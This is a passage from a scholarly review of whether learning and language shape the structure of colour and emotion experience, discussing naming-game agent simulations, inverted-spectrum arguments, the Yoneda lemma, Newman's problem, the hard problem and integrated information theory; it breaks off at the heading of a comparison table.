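The measurements also don't show whether learning the words permanently changed the visual areas. Although the researchers activated only the colour, activity could spread to the language areas and back. Silencing the language areas during the test would show whether the 9% difference depends on them. If the difference remained, learning the words would have changed the visual areas themselves. If it disappeared, the words would affect vision only while they are active, which would fit the finding that Russian speakers lose their advantage in distinguishing blues while rehearsing digits.

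Tomasello's team cites as support that the model reproduces Greek speakers' larger brain response to changes in blue. This is weak evidence now that Martinovic's group did not find a similar response in Russian speakers. The model's inputs are also so abstract that they could equally represent two similar dogs. The simulation shows that Hebbian learning can spread a word's effect back into areas that represent what someone sees, but not how large that effect is in people.

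### Agents that invent their own names

Tomasello's team chose the words, but agents in the Metropolis-Hastings naming game arrive at their own. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues had two agents play it with 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits. One agent saw the digits upright and the other saw them rotated by 45 degrees. Each agent compressed every picture into 12 numbers and used these to sort the pictures into ten clusters, one for each available sign.

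The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agents did not communicate, and each named the digits by itself. In the second, the listener adopted the speaker's sign with a probability that depended on how well it fitted the listener's representation. In the third, the listener accepted every sign. The researchers also ran an algorithm with access to both agents' representations, to see how well the agents could have done by pooling them. They then repeated all of these tests with 2,350 photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetable.

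Cohen's kappa measures how often the agents used the same sign, corrected for chance. If they used all ten signs equally often, a kappa of 0.91 would mean that they agreed on about 92% of the pictures. The adjusted Rand index measures how well an agent's groups matched the real digits or fruits. For both measures, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Where the table gives two values for the match, there is one for each agent.

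| Condition | Kappa, digits | Match, digits | Kappa, fruit | Match, fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.04 | 0.65, 0.68 | −0.08 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| Selective acceptance | 0.91 | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.76, 0.77 |
| Acceptance of everything | 0.81 | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.52, 0.50 |
| Pooled representations | – | 0.81 | – | 0.74 |

With selective acceptance, the agents agreed on signs and sorted the pictures better than either did alone, although nobody told them which digit was which. Because they saw each digit from different angles, they made different mistakes and could help correct each other's. When they accepted everything, they also adopted each other's mistakes and kept confusing 4 with 9.

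These scores describe how the agents used signs, but do not show whether naming changed their internal representations. The researchers could turn the effect of naming on representations on or off. When it was on, each agent retrained its compressing network so that a picture's point moved towards the centre of the cluster for that picture's current sign. When it was off, signs could change how the points were grouped but could not move them.

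Switching it off, so that naming could not change the agents' representations, lowered the match from 0.78 to about 0.71 for digits and from about 0.77 to 0.65 for fruit. But the agents' agreement on names (kappa) stayed at 0.91 for digits and was slightly higher for fruit, at 0.94. So when two simulated agents or two people agree on names, that is no evidence that their representations have become more alike.

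Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues provide evidence that representations changed when the switch was on, with plots in which pictures of the same digit move closer together. But an agent without a partner also moves its points towards its own clusters, so the plots do not show how much the communication contributed. The plots also reduce 12 dimensions to two, and one of the plotting methods preserves neighbours much better than distances. The team does not report a score for how similar the two agents' latent spaces became.

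### Emotions in agents with different bodies

Zhang and colleagues did calculate such a score, in a simulation based on Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. They used recordings of 24 actors speaking in eight emotional tones, such as happy, sad, angry and fearful. One agent received data from the men's recordings and the other from the women's. The data consisted of facial movements, features of the voice and a simulated bodily signal with two values, one for pleasantness and one for arousal. The signal fluctuated randomly but drifted towards a point set for each emotion, such as 0.9 for pleasantness and 0.5 for arousal when the actor sounded happy. The agents had nine signs and played under the same three conditions, with ten runs of each.

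| Measure | No communication | Selective acceptance | Acceptance of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on signs (kappa) | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Match with the actors' intended emotions | 0.28, 0.21 | 0.41, 0.35 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| Similarity of the two latent spaces | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

When the agents used all nine signs equally often, selective acceptance raised their agreement from about 12% of recordings to about 56%. Accepting everything did more harm here than with the digits, leaving both agents with worse categories than they would have formed alone.

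The match with the actors' emotions is less impressive because the researchers generated each simulated bodily signal from the emotion the actor was supposed to portray, which gave the agents a noisy version of the right answer. When the agents had only faces and voices, the match was just 0.19 and 0.20, even with selective acceptance. The simulation therefore does not show that emotion categories can arise from bodily feelings that are not already organised by emotion, though it is a fairer test of whether agents can come to agree on categories.

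Zhang and colleagues also gave the second agent a body unlike the first one's. In one version, happy recordings moved its bodily signal to −0.9 and −0.5, close to the point for sadness. The agents still reached a kappa of 0.49. In another version, the second agent's arousal signals were a quarter as strong, and kappa was 0.39. Communication helped this agent most with anger and fear, two emotions with high arousal. It classed 53% of angry recordings correctly, up from 31%, and 43% of fearful ones, up from 27%.

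Its partner did not benefit in the same way. The partner did worse on six of the eight emotions, and slightly better on two, than an agent whose partner had an identical body. Zhang and colleagues' results support the conclusion that two agents can share categories despite bodily differences, which is weaker than their suggestion that these differences help agents form richer categories. The match was slightly higher when one agent's happiness signal was reversed, but lower when its pleasantness or arousal signals were weak.

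The researchers compared the latent spaces using a form of representational similarity analysis. The similarity score was 0.18 without communication and 0.22 with it. They describe this difference as not significant, though they report no test for it, and conclude that naming affects the signs and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. With ten runs per condition and a standard deviation of 0.06 in each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.10, so the data are compatible with no effect, but also with communication increasing the similarity by half. With communication, the score rose by 0.02 to 0.04 in all four pairings that included bodily signals, and fell by 0.06 with faces and voices alone.

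### When signs change more than labels

Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to how little information the channel can carry. A sign chosen from nine carries at most 3.2 bits, while each recording contains about 25,000 numbers. They write that such a channel can change how agents categorise the recordings but not the geometry of the latent space.

Their own procedure contradicts this, because it estimates each point in the latent space from both the sensory data and the current sign, then uses the agreed signs to retrain the network. Naming affected perception in Taniguchi and Yoshida's simulation despite a narrow channel, in which each sign carried at most 3.3 bits. The amount of sensory data cannot explain the difference either, since each fruit photograph contained 30,000 numbers and the signs still improved how the agents grouped the fruit.

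The networks trained by de Vries's team provide further evidence that simple labels can reshape representations. Two networks learned from the same photographs, one with object labels and the other with scene labels, and they represented colour differently. A label of natural or man-made carries at most one bit per photograph. But the amount of information in a label matters less than whether learning from it changes the connections that produce the representation. Training changed those connections in both networks because it adjusted every layer to predict the labels.

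Another simulation, by Nomura and colleagues, shows the same for bodily goals. Two agents regulate their energy and temperature by choosing to eat, play, sleep, cool down or warm up, and they exchange one of 15 signs at each step. An agent whose sign is rejected shifts its preferences towards the bodily states that the other agent's sign would lead to. The agents' preferences converge along with their use of signs. This is unsurprising, since the simulation includes a rule that makes rejected signs change preferences, but it shows that agents can align their preferences as well as their labels by exchanging a few bits at a time.

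The timing of word learning may also matter. In Tomasello's simulation, the networks learned the colours before they learned any words, and the words then changed the visual distances by only a few per cent. In the naming games, agents kept revising their representations while they were agreeing on signs. Tomasello's order is more realistic, because human infants spend months looking at things before they understand words. Researchers could test whether the timing matters by introducing words at different stages of training.

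The difference in measures may explain most of the apparent conflict. Taniguchi and Yoshida's plots show whether pictures of the same digit move closer together within one agent. Zhang's score compares all the distances in one agent's space with all the distances in the other's. If the agents use nine signs equally often, eight out of nine pairs of recordings have different signs. For those pairs, the signs show only that the two recordings belong to different categories, not how far apart the categories should be.

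Suppose Anna and Ben always agree on which faces to call joyful, fearful or angry. In Anna's latent space, joy is at 0 on a line, fear at 1 and anger at 3. In Ben's, joy is also at 0, but anger is at 1 and fear at 3. Kappa is then 1, but the correlation between Anna's distances and Ben's is −1, because the two emotions that are closest for Anna are furthest apart for Ben. They could not discover this difference by playing the naming game, and nothing in the game would push them to remove it.

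The results are therefore compatible with the view that single names make things with the same name more alike to an agent, and may make things with different names less alike, while the senses mostly determine how the groups are arranged. For colour, separate names might make the reds more alike and the blues more alike, but they would not put pink closer to red than to blue. Agents would probably need distributional semantics to learn that from language. One could test this by training the same agents on either isolated names or sentences, then measuring how tightly each category clusters and how the categories are arranged.

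### Signals about an agent's own state

The naming game assumes that agents want to name things they can both see. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, instead ask whether agents will develop signals about themselves. They avoid language models because a model trained on human text may produce "I" only because people do. Their two agents start without words or any built-in representation of a self, although they admit that the task's design still reflects human knowledge.

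The agents learn a shared task by trial and error. Each sees only its own state but must know the other's to succeed, and they can exchange one of seven tokens at each of ten steps. Wu and Xiao report that the messages come to carry mainly the sender's own state, and that each agent keeps a record of that state over time. Neither result is surprising, as they acknowledge, because an agent's own state is the only useful thing it can report and the network's design includes a memory.

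Their main finding concerns an echo. Each agent receives back the message that it has sent, which may differ from the one it intended to send. The agents learn to detect such mismatches and respond to them. An obvious objection is that the researchers supplied the echo and the agents merely learned to use it. Wu and Xiao therefore added four controls:

- In the first, the echo comes from the same agent in a different episode. It contains the usual mix of tokens but is unrelated to the current message, so comparing the two is useless.
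- In the second, both agents' messages come back in random order and without labels, so an agent has to work out which one is its own.
- The third measures how much an agent's next message helps its partner after a mismatch.
- In the fourth, the sender's state can change after it has sent a message. This distinguishes repeating the old message from reporting the new state.

Wu and Xiao use these controls to separate what the environment supplies from what the agents learn. The environment supplies the echo, while the agents have to learn to keep track of what they meant to send, recognise which feedback concerns their own message and decide how to respond. The comparison with the first control is the most informative, because an agent that reacts only to how often each token appears should behave the same with an unrelated echo.

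Comparing a message with its echo is self-monitoring in a modest sense. Early Ethernet cards detected when another computer's signal had collided with their own and resent the message, but few people would say that the cards had a concept of themselves. Wu and Xiao's agents learned to monitor their messages, whereas engineers designed the cards to do so. The result suggests that the need to communicate can create internal structure as well as labels, since without a listener the agents would have had little reason to make the comparison. It does not bear on how one experience resembles another, and Wu and Xiao deliberately leave open whether such agents have any experience.

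### From distances to experience

Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues treat changes in a model's representations as indicators of *potential* changes in experience. Tomasello's team goes further and describes the English copy as perceiving the two blues as one category, although the team measured the distance between patterns of activity and did not give the network a discrimination task. Such a task would show what the network can tell apart, but not how anything looks to it.

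The simulation also cannot establish which distances correspond to experience. A second word for blue makes the two shades 51% more different if all ten areas count, but only 9% more different if just the visual areas count. Someone who thinks hearing the word *sinij* in one's head is part of what it is like to see dark blue might choose the first figure, and someone who thinks colour experience depends only on vision would choose the second. Running the simulation again will not settle this, because both people would predict the same activity.

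The simulated emotions raise a similar problem, because only the researchers' description makes 0.9 pleasant and −0.9 unpleasant. As with an inverted spectrum, reversing every pleasantness value for both agents need not change their categories or their agreement on signs. So when Zhang's second agent receives −0.9 for pleasantness from a happy recording, this does not show that happiness feels bad to it.

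## Does structure capture what an experience is like?

John Locke wondered whether two people's colours could be reversed, like pleasantness in Zhang's simulated agents. A violet would then give one person the colour experience that a marigold gives the other. Both would call the violet blue, and neither would find out. If such a reversal is possible, relations among experiences do not determine what the experiences are like, and structuralism about qualia is false.

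### Inverted colours

The argument from inversion runs as follows.

1. Some rearrangement of the colours preserves every relation among them.
2. Two people could differ by exactly that rearrangement.
3. Their experiences would then have the same structure but different qualities, so structure does not determine quality.

The hue circle shows what the first premise requires. We can assign each hue an angle, with red at 0°, yellow at 90°, green at 180° and blue at 270°. Reflecting the circle about the line through yellow and blue moves a hue at angle θ to 180° − θ. Red and green swap places, yellow and blue stay put, and orange moves from 45° to 135°, where yellowish green was. The angle between any two hues stays the same, and so does their similarity if it depends only on that angle. Someone whose hues were reflected would see a tomato as we see grass, but she would still call it red and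 find a carrot's colour to be between a tomato's and a lemon's.

Real colours also vary in lightness and vividness, which makes the structure lopsided. The most vivid yellow is light and the most vivid blue is dark. If someone's yellow and blue were swapped while lightness stayed the same, a lemon would have to look a very light and very vivid blue to her, and human colour space contains no such blue.

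In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer considered the possible colour swaps and concluded that reversing the whole rainbow would show up in behaviour, but that three others might not: red with green; yellow with blue and light with dark; and all of these at once. Even these three might be detectable, depending on whether certain colour categories matter. English has a basic word for light red (pink) but none for light green. If pink stands out from red in experience more than light green does from green, the behaviour of a person with red and green swapped should reveal the swap.

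Constructive accounts make this clue less useful, because an asymmetry can expose an inversion only if it exists before learning. Suppose pink stands out only because people learn the word. A child with inverted colour experience would learn the word too, but would apply it to experiences that the rest of us would call light green. Those experiences would then stand out for her, and nobody could detect the inversion. The same goes for learned associations. According to *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), the nature of colour experience also depends on relations outside the colour space. One such relation might be the link between red and heat, but if people learn that link from fires and embers, an inverted person will attach it to whatever colour experience fires give her.

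The alignment of Kawakita's groups showed that some asymmetry clearly exists, which counts against the first premise. *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) denies that this rescues functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role determines what kind of state it is. It argues that the asymmetries are an accident of how our visual systems are built. A creature with more regular colour vision could still have an inverted twin, so structure would not determine quality in general, even if it happened to do so in us. The commentary also argues that many rearrangements are still possible under Palmer's constraints.

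*The scrambling theorem* (2006) goes further and offers a proof that any one-to-one scrambling of colours is logically possible, even if the colour space is asymmetrical. But if only red and blue changed places for someone, she would have to judge her blue experience of a tomato to be very like her pink experience of a rose for her behaviour to stay the same. Either she is wrong about how alike her own experiences feel, or blue feels close to pink for her. A structuralist can deny that both descriptions make sense, since an experience that is close to pink, far from green, and so on for every other colour would be red. Showing that scrambling is logically possible also doesn't show that it could really happen, since logic alone does not rule out water that contains no hydrogen.

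The inversion argument therefore refutes structuralism for any perfectly symmetrical domain of experience. Human colour experience has an asymmetrical structure, and whether its quality could vary while that structure stayed the same remains disputed. The argument does not undermine the claims about learning and language, because two people with inverted colours could both have acquired the same structure by looking and talking. Nor does it undermine the constructive method, as long as researchers use that method only to study structure.

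The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Is your red my red?*, criticises the inference from shared structure to shared colour experiences. He was responding to Kawakita's study, which *New Scientist* had described as the strongest evidence yet that people have the same colour experiences. Allen argues that a difference anywhere in a structure changes the relationships throughout it, so if I see red differently from you, I also see every other colour differently. The objection is partly misdirected, since Kawakita and colleagues say explicitly that matching structures are not enough to show that two people have the same qualia.

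Allen's point about holism is a bigger problem for structuralists. If the quality of blue consists in its relations to all other colours, then a colour-blind person, for whom red and green lie close together, must also see a different blue. Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that people whose structures do not map exactly onto each other necessarily have different experiences. Taken strictly, this means that hardly any two people experience any colour the same way, because small differences in structure are surely common. Structuralists can say instead that a small difference in structure makes a small difference in quality. This is plausible, but they then need a way to measure how much the quality of each colour changes when the structure does.

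### The argument from the Yoneda lemma

Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, use the Yoneda lemma from category theory to try to justify describing experiences by their relations. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Every object has an arrow to itself, and an arrow from A to B combines with an arrow from B to C to give an arrow from A to C. The lemma implies that two objects count as the same within the category exactly when their relations to all its objects match.

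Positive whole numbers are an easy example, with an arrow from one number to another whenever the first divides the second. If a number's only divisors are 1, 2, 3 and 6, it must be 6. Since 6 divides itself, it also divides any number with the same divisors. That number divides itself too, so it must divide 6. The two numbers therefore divide each other, and positive numbers that divide each other are equal.

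Tsuchiya and Saigo treat experiences as the objects, and draw an arrow between two experiences when they are nearly indistinguishable in colour. They apply this to an illusion in which two physically identical grey squares on a checkerboard look very different because one appears to lie in shadow. The two squares also relate differently to the squares around them. When Tsuchiya and Saigo painted the surrounding squares white, the two greys looked the same to Saigo. To Tsuchiya they looked much more alike than before, but still distinguishable. Tsuchiya and Saigo admit that the lemma is never surprising in a case this simple.

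The relation they chose does not form a category. Le (2025), in *Enriched Categories Applied to Qualia Spaces*, gives the example of turquoise, which may count as similar to both green and blue although green does not count as similar to blue. There are then arrows from green to turquoise and from turquoise to blue, but not the arrow from green to blue that a category requires. Goodman used this kind of failure to recover the order of the shades. One could add the missing arrows, but a chain of nearly indistinguishable shades connects every colour to every other, so the lemma would then make all colours the same.

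Tsuchiya, Saigo and Steven Phillips later replaced the yes-or-no arrows with degrees of dissimilarity. As Le explains, this works if every experience is at distance zero from itself and the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Distances need not be the same in both directions, so the approach allows red to seem more like pink than pink seems like red. Whether people's raw ratings satisfy the second condition is an empirical question. Kawakita's analysis cannot answer it, because it places the colours in an ordinary space, where distances always satisfy that condition.

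Even with distances, the lemma does not support structuralism. It identifies red by a list of its distances from pink, blue and everything else, which is informative only to someone who already knows which experiences are pink and blue. Structuralists need relations to determine qualities without any qualities given in advance.

Kleiner's example of three equally different colours distinguishes the two ideas. Each colour is at distance zero only from itself, so each has its own list of distances, and by the lemma all three are distinct. Yet any two can be swapped without changing the structure. Since the lemma holds in both symmetrical and asymmetrical spaces, it cannot rule out an inverted spectrum.

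The lemma also applies only to objects within one category. Tsuchiya and Saigo suggest using it to find out whether red looks the same at the centre of a person's vision as at the edge. This is sensible because one person can compare both reds with her other experiences. To compare my red with yours in the same way, someone would have to compare my experiences directly with yours, which nobody can do.

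Tsuchiya and Saigo therefore have to assume that relations capture everything about a colour, which they present as a hypothesis. They support it by noting that no clinical report describes a patient who lost red but kept the other colours, whereas people often forget a single word or concept. They suggest that colour experiences cannot exist without the whole set of relations. But brain damage usually destroys tissue that helps process many colours, so a patient would be unlikely to lose only red even if red had a quality of its own.

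Tsuchiya and Saigo also discuss an objection about Karl, an unfamiliar creature who finds one shape more like a second than a third. We can't tell from this whether Karl's three experiences are reds, greens or smells. They answer that a complete collection of relations would settle the matter. More relations do exclude more possibilities, but a complete collection would identify Karl's experience as red only if no other kind of experience had the same pattern of relations. The lemma gives no reason to believe that. Fuyama (2019), in *Commentary for "Understanding Consciousness Through Category Theory"*, had already asked whether an earlier version of the proposal was verifiable or new. The lemma does encourage the good research practice of having people compare red with many other experiences instead of asking them to describe it.

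### Newman's problem

The mathematician Max Newman raised a different difficulty in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Applied to experience, it goes like this:

1. A purely abstract structure specifies only that some relation or other, with a certain pattern, holds among some items.
2. In any collection with enough members, one can define a relation with that pattern.
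3. To say that colour experience has the structure is therefore to say almost nothing, except that there are enough colours.

Suppose we number the 93 colours in Kawakita's experiment from 1 to 93, and number 93 teaspoons the same way. We then define the distance between spoons 12 and 40 as the distance between colours 12 and 40, and do the same for all 4,278 pairs. The spoons now have the structure of human colour experience, although they haven't physically changed.

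Structuralists can reply that they mean felt similarity, not just any relation. Assigning two spoons a small number does not make them feel alike. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) develops this idea into a definition. On earlier approaches, a structure belonged to experience if it was about aspects of experience and satisfied the right axioms. These conditions allowed arbitrary redefinitions and even incompatible structures. The paper also requires that some aspect of experience correspond to the structure, and people have to examine their experience carefully to find out whether one does.

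This solves Newman's problem, but structuralists hoped to explain what experiences are like in terms of structure, and their account now includes a relation that is itself a matter of what experiences are like. Replacing 93 separate qualities with one relation is still progress, much as a genealogist can define "cousin" and "great-aunt" using only "parent", "male" and "female". But the relation remains unexplained, and quality is no longer purely a matter of abstract structure.

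Structuralists could specify a causal relation instead. Paßler and Doerig's test for neural structures requires that people's similarity ratings depend on the structure. The spoons fail this test because nobody's ratings depend on them. The test avoids the circularity because it doesn't mention feeling, but a machine without feelings could presumably pass it.

Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, offer an answer from integrated information theory. They hold that each quality has an internal structure, and that colours are related as they are because of it, so red resembles orange because of what each is like inside. Hendren and colleagues concede that nobody can yet describe the internal structure of red. Introspection cannot break it down, and "color kernel", their term for a colour's physical counterpart, is a placeholder for now.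 The internal relations are also causal, so this answer too depends on naming a particular relation.

*Are observers reducible to structures?* (2023) draws a much larger conclusion from a related puzzle. It argues that the structure of a carbon atom could exist in any possible parameter space, so structure cannot be what makes the atom real or an observer conscious, and it concludes that all physical properties have their basis in sentience. Newman's problem does not require this conclusion, since the problem disappears once someone specifies which relation the structure consists of.

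Newman's problem mainly threatens the purest form of structuralism, but it also matters in practice for the constructive method. A researcher who can choose freely among a network's layers and distance measures has a milder version of the freedom that creates the problem, because she can pick whichever relations best match the human data. She should choose the layer and the measure before she looks at those data, or test her choice on colours she did not use to make it.

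### Structure without experience

Structure would not be enough for experience if a system could have every relation found in human colour experience, have those relations influence its answers as they do ours, and still feel nothing. Palmer argued for this conclusion with an imaginary "color machine", whose internal states are related to one another as human colour experiences are. Real systems now come close on a small scale, since GPT-4's colour ratings align almost perfectly with people's. As Allen says, this does not show that language models have colour experiences.

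Functionalists respond that these systems do not have the same structure. Viger (1999), in *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences*, argues that Palmer greatly underestimates how complex a system with the structure of human colour experience would have to be. On this view, the brain actively produces experience through processes that scientists can investigate, and a device that only sorts colours lacks most of them. GPT-4's match covers only the distances between 93 colours, not how red catches a person's attention or affects their mood.

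That is a fair answer to the particular examples. But someone who thinks the small machine feels nothing can imagine a larger one with all the missing relations and still have the intuition that it feels nothing. A functionalist will have the opposite intuition, or distrust intuitions about machines nobody has built. Adding more structure to the example does not resolve the disagreement.

Researchers who use structural methods can avoid this objection by claiming only that a structural match is necessary for having the same experience, as Kawakita's and Taniguchi's groups do. The objection therefore counts against structuralism as an account of what makes a state conscious, but does not affect the claims about learning and language. Its only consequence for the constructive method is that a network with a matching structure need not experience colour itself.

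Matching phenomenal structures are at best necessary for two people to have the same experience, and researchers compare ratings rather than the structures themselves. Two people with identical experiences could give different ratings because they use the scale differently or, as with Saysani's labelled cards, know different facts. So different ratings show a difference in experience only if the researcher can rule out other explanations.

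### More shades than names

The next argument, about language, is that names cannot be the source of all the structure in colour experience. People can distinguish far more shades than they have everyday names for, and a name does not mark the differences among the shades it covers.

Information theory gives a rough size for the gap. If a speaker uses the eleven basic English colour words equally often, each word carries log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, and unequal use lowers the average. Picking out one of Kawakita's 93 colours takes log₂ 93, or about 6.5 bits, so each name covers more than eight of these colours on average. The gap is presumably much wider for experience as a whole. Fernando and colleagues point out that a single word corresponds to a vast number of low-level patterns of sensing and acting, so it cannot refer uniquely to any of them. They also cite an experiment in which people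 retained much more detail from a scene than they could report.

But people can combine words. A colour word can take "light", "dark" or neither, and also "vivid", "greyish" or neither, which gives nine versions of each word. The eight colour words other than black, white and grey therefore give 72 descriptions, and phrases such as "bluish green" take the total well past 93. Six-character hex codes distinguish over 16 million colours. In principle, a language can describe colour to any degree of precision.

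The calculation also covers only a single utterance, but people hear the same words many times. Suppose that speakers call one shade green nine times in ten and another shade green six times in ten, and otherwise call them blue. A listener who hears both shades named often enough could learn that the second is closer to blue, even though speakers say only "green" or "blue". Speakers who sample honestly in the Metropolis-Hastings naming game would pass on this kind of information.

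Neither reply implies that sighted people get fine colour structure from language. To learn that speakers disagree about a particular shade, a listener has to recognise that shade when she sees it again, so she must already be able to tell it apart from similar shades. Likewise, the description "greyish light blue" helps her find the right paint chip only if the chips look different to her. For a person born blind, however, such descriptions may be almost the only source of colour structure.

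Defenders of the claim about language can accept this and limit language's role to categories, which fits the levels of experience that Taniguchi and colleagues distinguish. A coarse label could still change a fine structure that already exists, as it did in some of the simulations. The argument from fineness of grain therefore rules out the strong view that words create the differences between shades. It does not count against the weaker claim that language helps to shape colour structure, or the claim that people learn this structure by looking.

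### The hard problem

Suppose that researchers succeed completely. They know how every human experience relates to every other, how much of the pattern people learn, and what language contributes. Chalmers's hard problem would remain:

1. An account of structure explains how experiences relate to one another and how those relations arise.
2. However complete the account is, one can still ask why the processes it describes come with any experience at all.
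3. So an account of structure does not explain why there is experience.

Hendren and colleagues quote Chalmers's view that consciousness "will always be a further fact relative to structural and dynamic facts". *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which all the usual physical activity occurs without a stream of consciousness. Chalmers concludes that the world contains phenomenal properties as well as physical ones. Physicalists reply that once all the physical properties are in place, consciousness follows automatically.

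A structuralist such as Loorits can reject the second premise. If a quality is nothing but a structure, and that structure is a pattern of brain activity, then explaining the pattern explains the quality. On this view, the question still seems open only because people cannot tell by introspection that a quality such as red has any structure. This position is coherent, but it depends on an identity that needs support. Hendren and colleagues call an identity "brute" if it is asserted without a reason, and they think even very thorough correspondences between brain and experience will seem brute if the explanation starts from physics. They start instead from the properties of experience and ask what physical structure would have them. Their identity is better motivated as a result, though they still describe it as a conjecture.

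Illusionists also reject the second premise, but for a different reason. They hold that experience, in the sense that creates the hard problem, does not exist, and that we should instead explain why people believe it does. Fernando and colleagues list the intuitions that Chalmers thinks such an explanation must cover, including that consciousness is hard to explain, that it is not physical, and that someone else might be experiencing green when I am experiencing red. An illusionist who explained all of these would also weaken the argument from inversion, which relies on the last one.

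Many people find illusionism unbelievable. If it seems to someone that they are in pain, the seeming itself appears to be an experience, and illusionists have to reinterpret it as a judgment or a disposition to react. Constructive accounts could stay almost unchanged under this reinterpretation. "Red is more like pink than like blue" would describe how people judge and respond to colours, and researchers could still ask how people learn to respond that way and whether words affect it.

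Taniguchi and colleagues give the simplest reply: they accept the conclusion and explain only structure. Kawakita and colleagues similarly decline to say whether experience has a purely private aspect that no comparison could reveal. This position leaves the claims about learning, language and method intact, since none of them implies an answer to the hard problem. But anyone who holds it can no longer present progress on structure as progress on why there is experience.

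Tsuchiya, who co-wrote both papers, has been more ambitious elsewhere. Closer to Truth lists a forthcoming chapter of his whose title includes the phrase "Qualia Periodic Table for the dissolution of the Hard Problem". The comparison with chemistry is good, but it supports a more modest hope. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements by weight and chemical similarity in 1869, nearly three decades before J. J. Thomson discovered the electron. The table revealed a pattern that Mendeleev used to correctly predict missing elements, but explaining why the pattern exists required a theory of what goes on inside atoms.

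## Rival explanations and the tests that could separate them

Some researchers explain the pattern of similarities among colours by the fixed wiring of the eye and brain, some by years of looking at things, and some by the causal structure of the brain at the moment of experience. All of them have to explain why red looks more like pink than like blue without giving language the role that Taniguchi and colleagues give it.

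### Fixed physiology

The retina has three types of cone, the receptors for daylight vision. They respond best to long, middle and short wavelengths (L, M and S), but their ranges overlap, so ordinary light never excites one type alone. The vision scientist John Mollon explains in Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025) that other cells in the retina extract the ratios between the responses of different cones, and that the brain receives these ratios instead of the level of each response.

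On this account, pink resembles red because pink light is roughly a mixture of red and white. Suppose a red light excites the L, M and S cones by 60, 20 and 0, a white light by 100 each, and a blue light by 10, 20 and 100. Half the red plus half the white gives 80, 60 and 50, which is a pink. Dividing each response by the total for that light gives (0.75, 0.25, 0) for red, (0.42, 0.32, 0.26) for pink and (0.08, 0.15, 0.77) for blue. The distance from red is then 0.43 to pink and 1.03 to blue. Mixtures of red and blue light fall between red and blue, which is why purple can join the ends of the spectrum into a circle.

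But cone responses alone do not predict people's judgments very well. Distances in CIELAB, a colour space calculated from measurements equivalent to cone responses, matched only 4 of Kawakita's 93 colours. Defenders of the physiological account can say that fixed wiring in the cortex explains the mismatch.

Experiments on single cones also show that the colour a person sees depends partly on how the nervous system uses each cone's signal. Sabesan, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *The elementary representation of spatial and color vision in the human retina*, corrected the blur of the eye so precisely that they could stimulate one cone at a time and ask people what they saw. With the same technique, Schmidt, Sabesan and colleagues (2018), in *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones*, found that most L and M cones consistently produced white sensations,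 while a smaller group repeatedly produced a hue. According to Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision*, a cone's type helps to predict the colour, but cones of the same type vary considerably in the colour they produce. Genes could determine how the nervous system uses each cone's signal, or the brain could learn this from which cones tend to respond together.

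### Learning by looking

The second rival explanation is that the cones limit what people can see, but the brain learns how to arrange colours from the things it sees. Red cloth fades to pink, and a red petal looks paler where it catches the light. A brain that predicts its input would do well to represent red and pink similarly, because one often turns into the other or appears next to it. Huh and colleagues recovered a human-like colour structure from photographs in much the same way.

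Taniguchi and colleagues agree with most of this. They consider multisensory experience of the world an essential source of both language and phenomenal structure. The dispute is over whether language adds anything to what people learn by looking, so evidence that people learn colour structure does not favour either side.

### Intrinsic causal structure

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) is about what an experience consists of, whereas the other accounts are about how people came to have experiences with a certain structure, so IIT is compatible with any of them. Masafumi Oizumi, one of Taniguchi's co-authors, helped write the 2014 version of IIT.

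To work out a system's cause-effect structure, one examines every subset of its connected units. The present state of a subset constrains what some units could have been doing just before (its cause) and what some will do next (its effect). A subset counts as a causal distinction if it does this in a way that its parts do not separately. Distinctions are related where their causes and effects overlap. All the distinctions and relations together form the structure that IIT identifies with the experience. The form of this structure gives the quality of consciousness, and Φ, a measure of how far the system is more than its parts, gives the amount.

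Grasso, Hendren and Tononi apply this to space in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*. Their example is a row of seven cells in the visual cortex, A to G, each linked in both directions to its neighbours and responding to its own small part of the visual field. Together, C, D and E have both their cause and their effect in those same three cells. The authors call this reflexivity and match it to the way a place in the visual field, which they call a spot, seems simply to be there.

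Three kinds of relation bind spots into a space. The spot CDE includes CD and lies within BCDEF, which gives it a size. It connects with DEF because the two overlap on DE, which is itself a spot, and the overlap puts them at a definite distance from each other. CDE and DEF also fuse into CDEF, which contains both and nothing else, so the space has no gaps. If the links ran only one way along the row, CDE would have its cause in D and E and its effect in C and D. Grasso and colleagues match this shifted pattern to time, in which each moment seems to point away from itself, towards what has just passed.

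Colour is much harder for IIT to explain, because we cannot break it down by introspection. Grasso and colleagues conjecture that a small, tightly interconnected group of cells specifies each colour's kernel. Red would then resemble pink because their kernels are alike. But they acknowledge that the calculations are still infeasible for realistic systems, since seven cells have 127 subsets to examine and twenty have more than a million. So far, IIT only suggests what form an explanation of red and pink might take.

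The theory allows for learning. Someone who cannot read sees the letter S as a mark, whereas a reader sees it as an instance of a letter that can take several shapes. Grasso and colleagues match the reader's experience to a branching hierarchy of connections in the visual system, which learning would have to build or adjust. Taniguchi and colleagues also expect learned concepts to matter most when people recognise objects, so a change in how letters look to someone after learning to read would not distinguish the two accounts.

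### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account predicts for five interventions or comparisons. Accounts with the same letter in a column predict the same result. A dash means the account makes no definite prediction.

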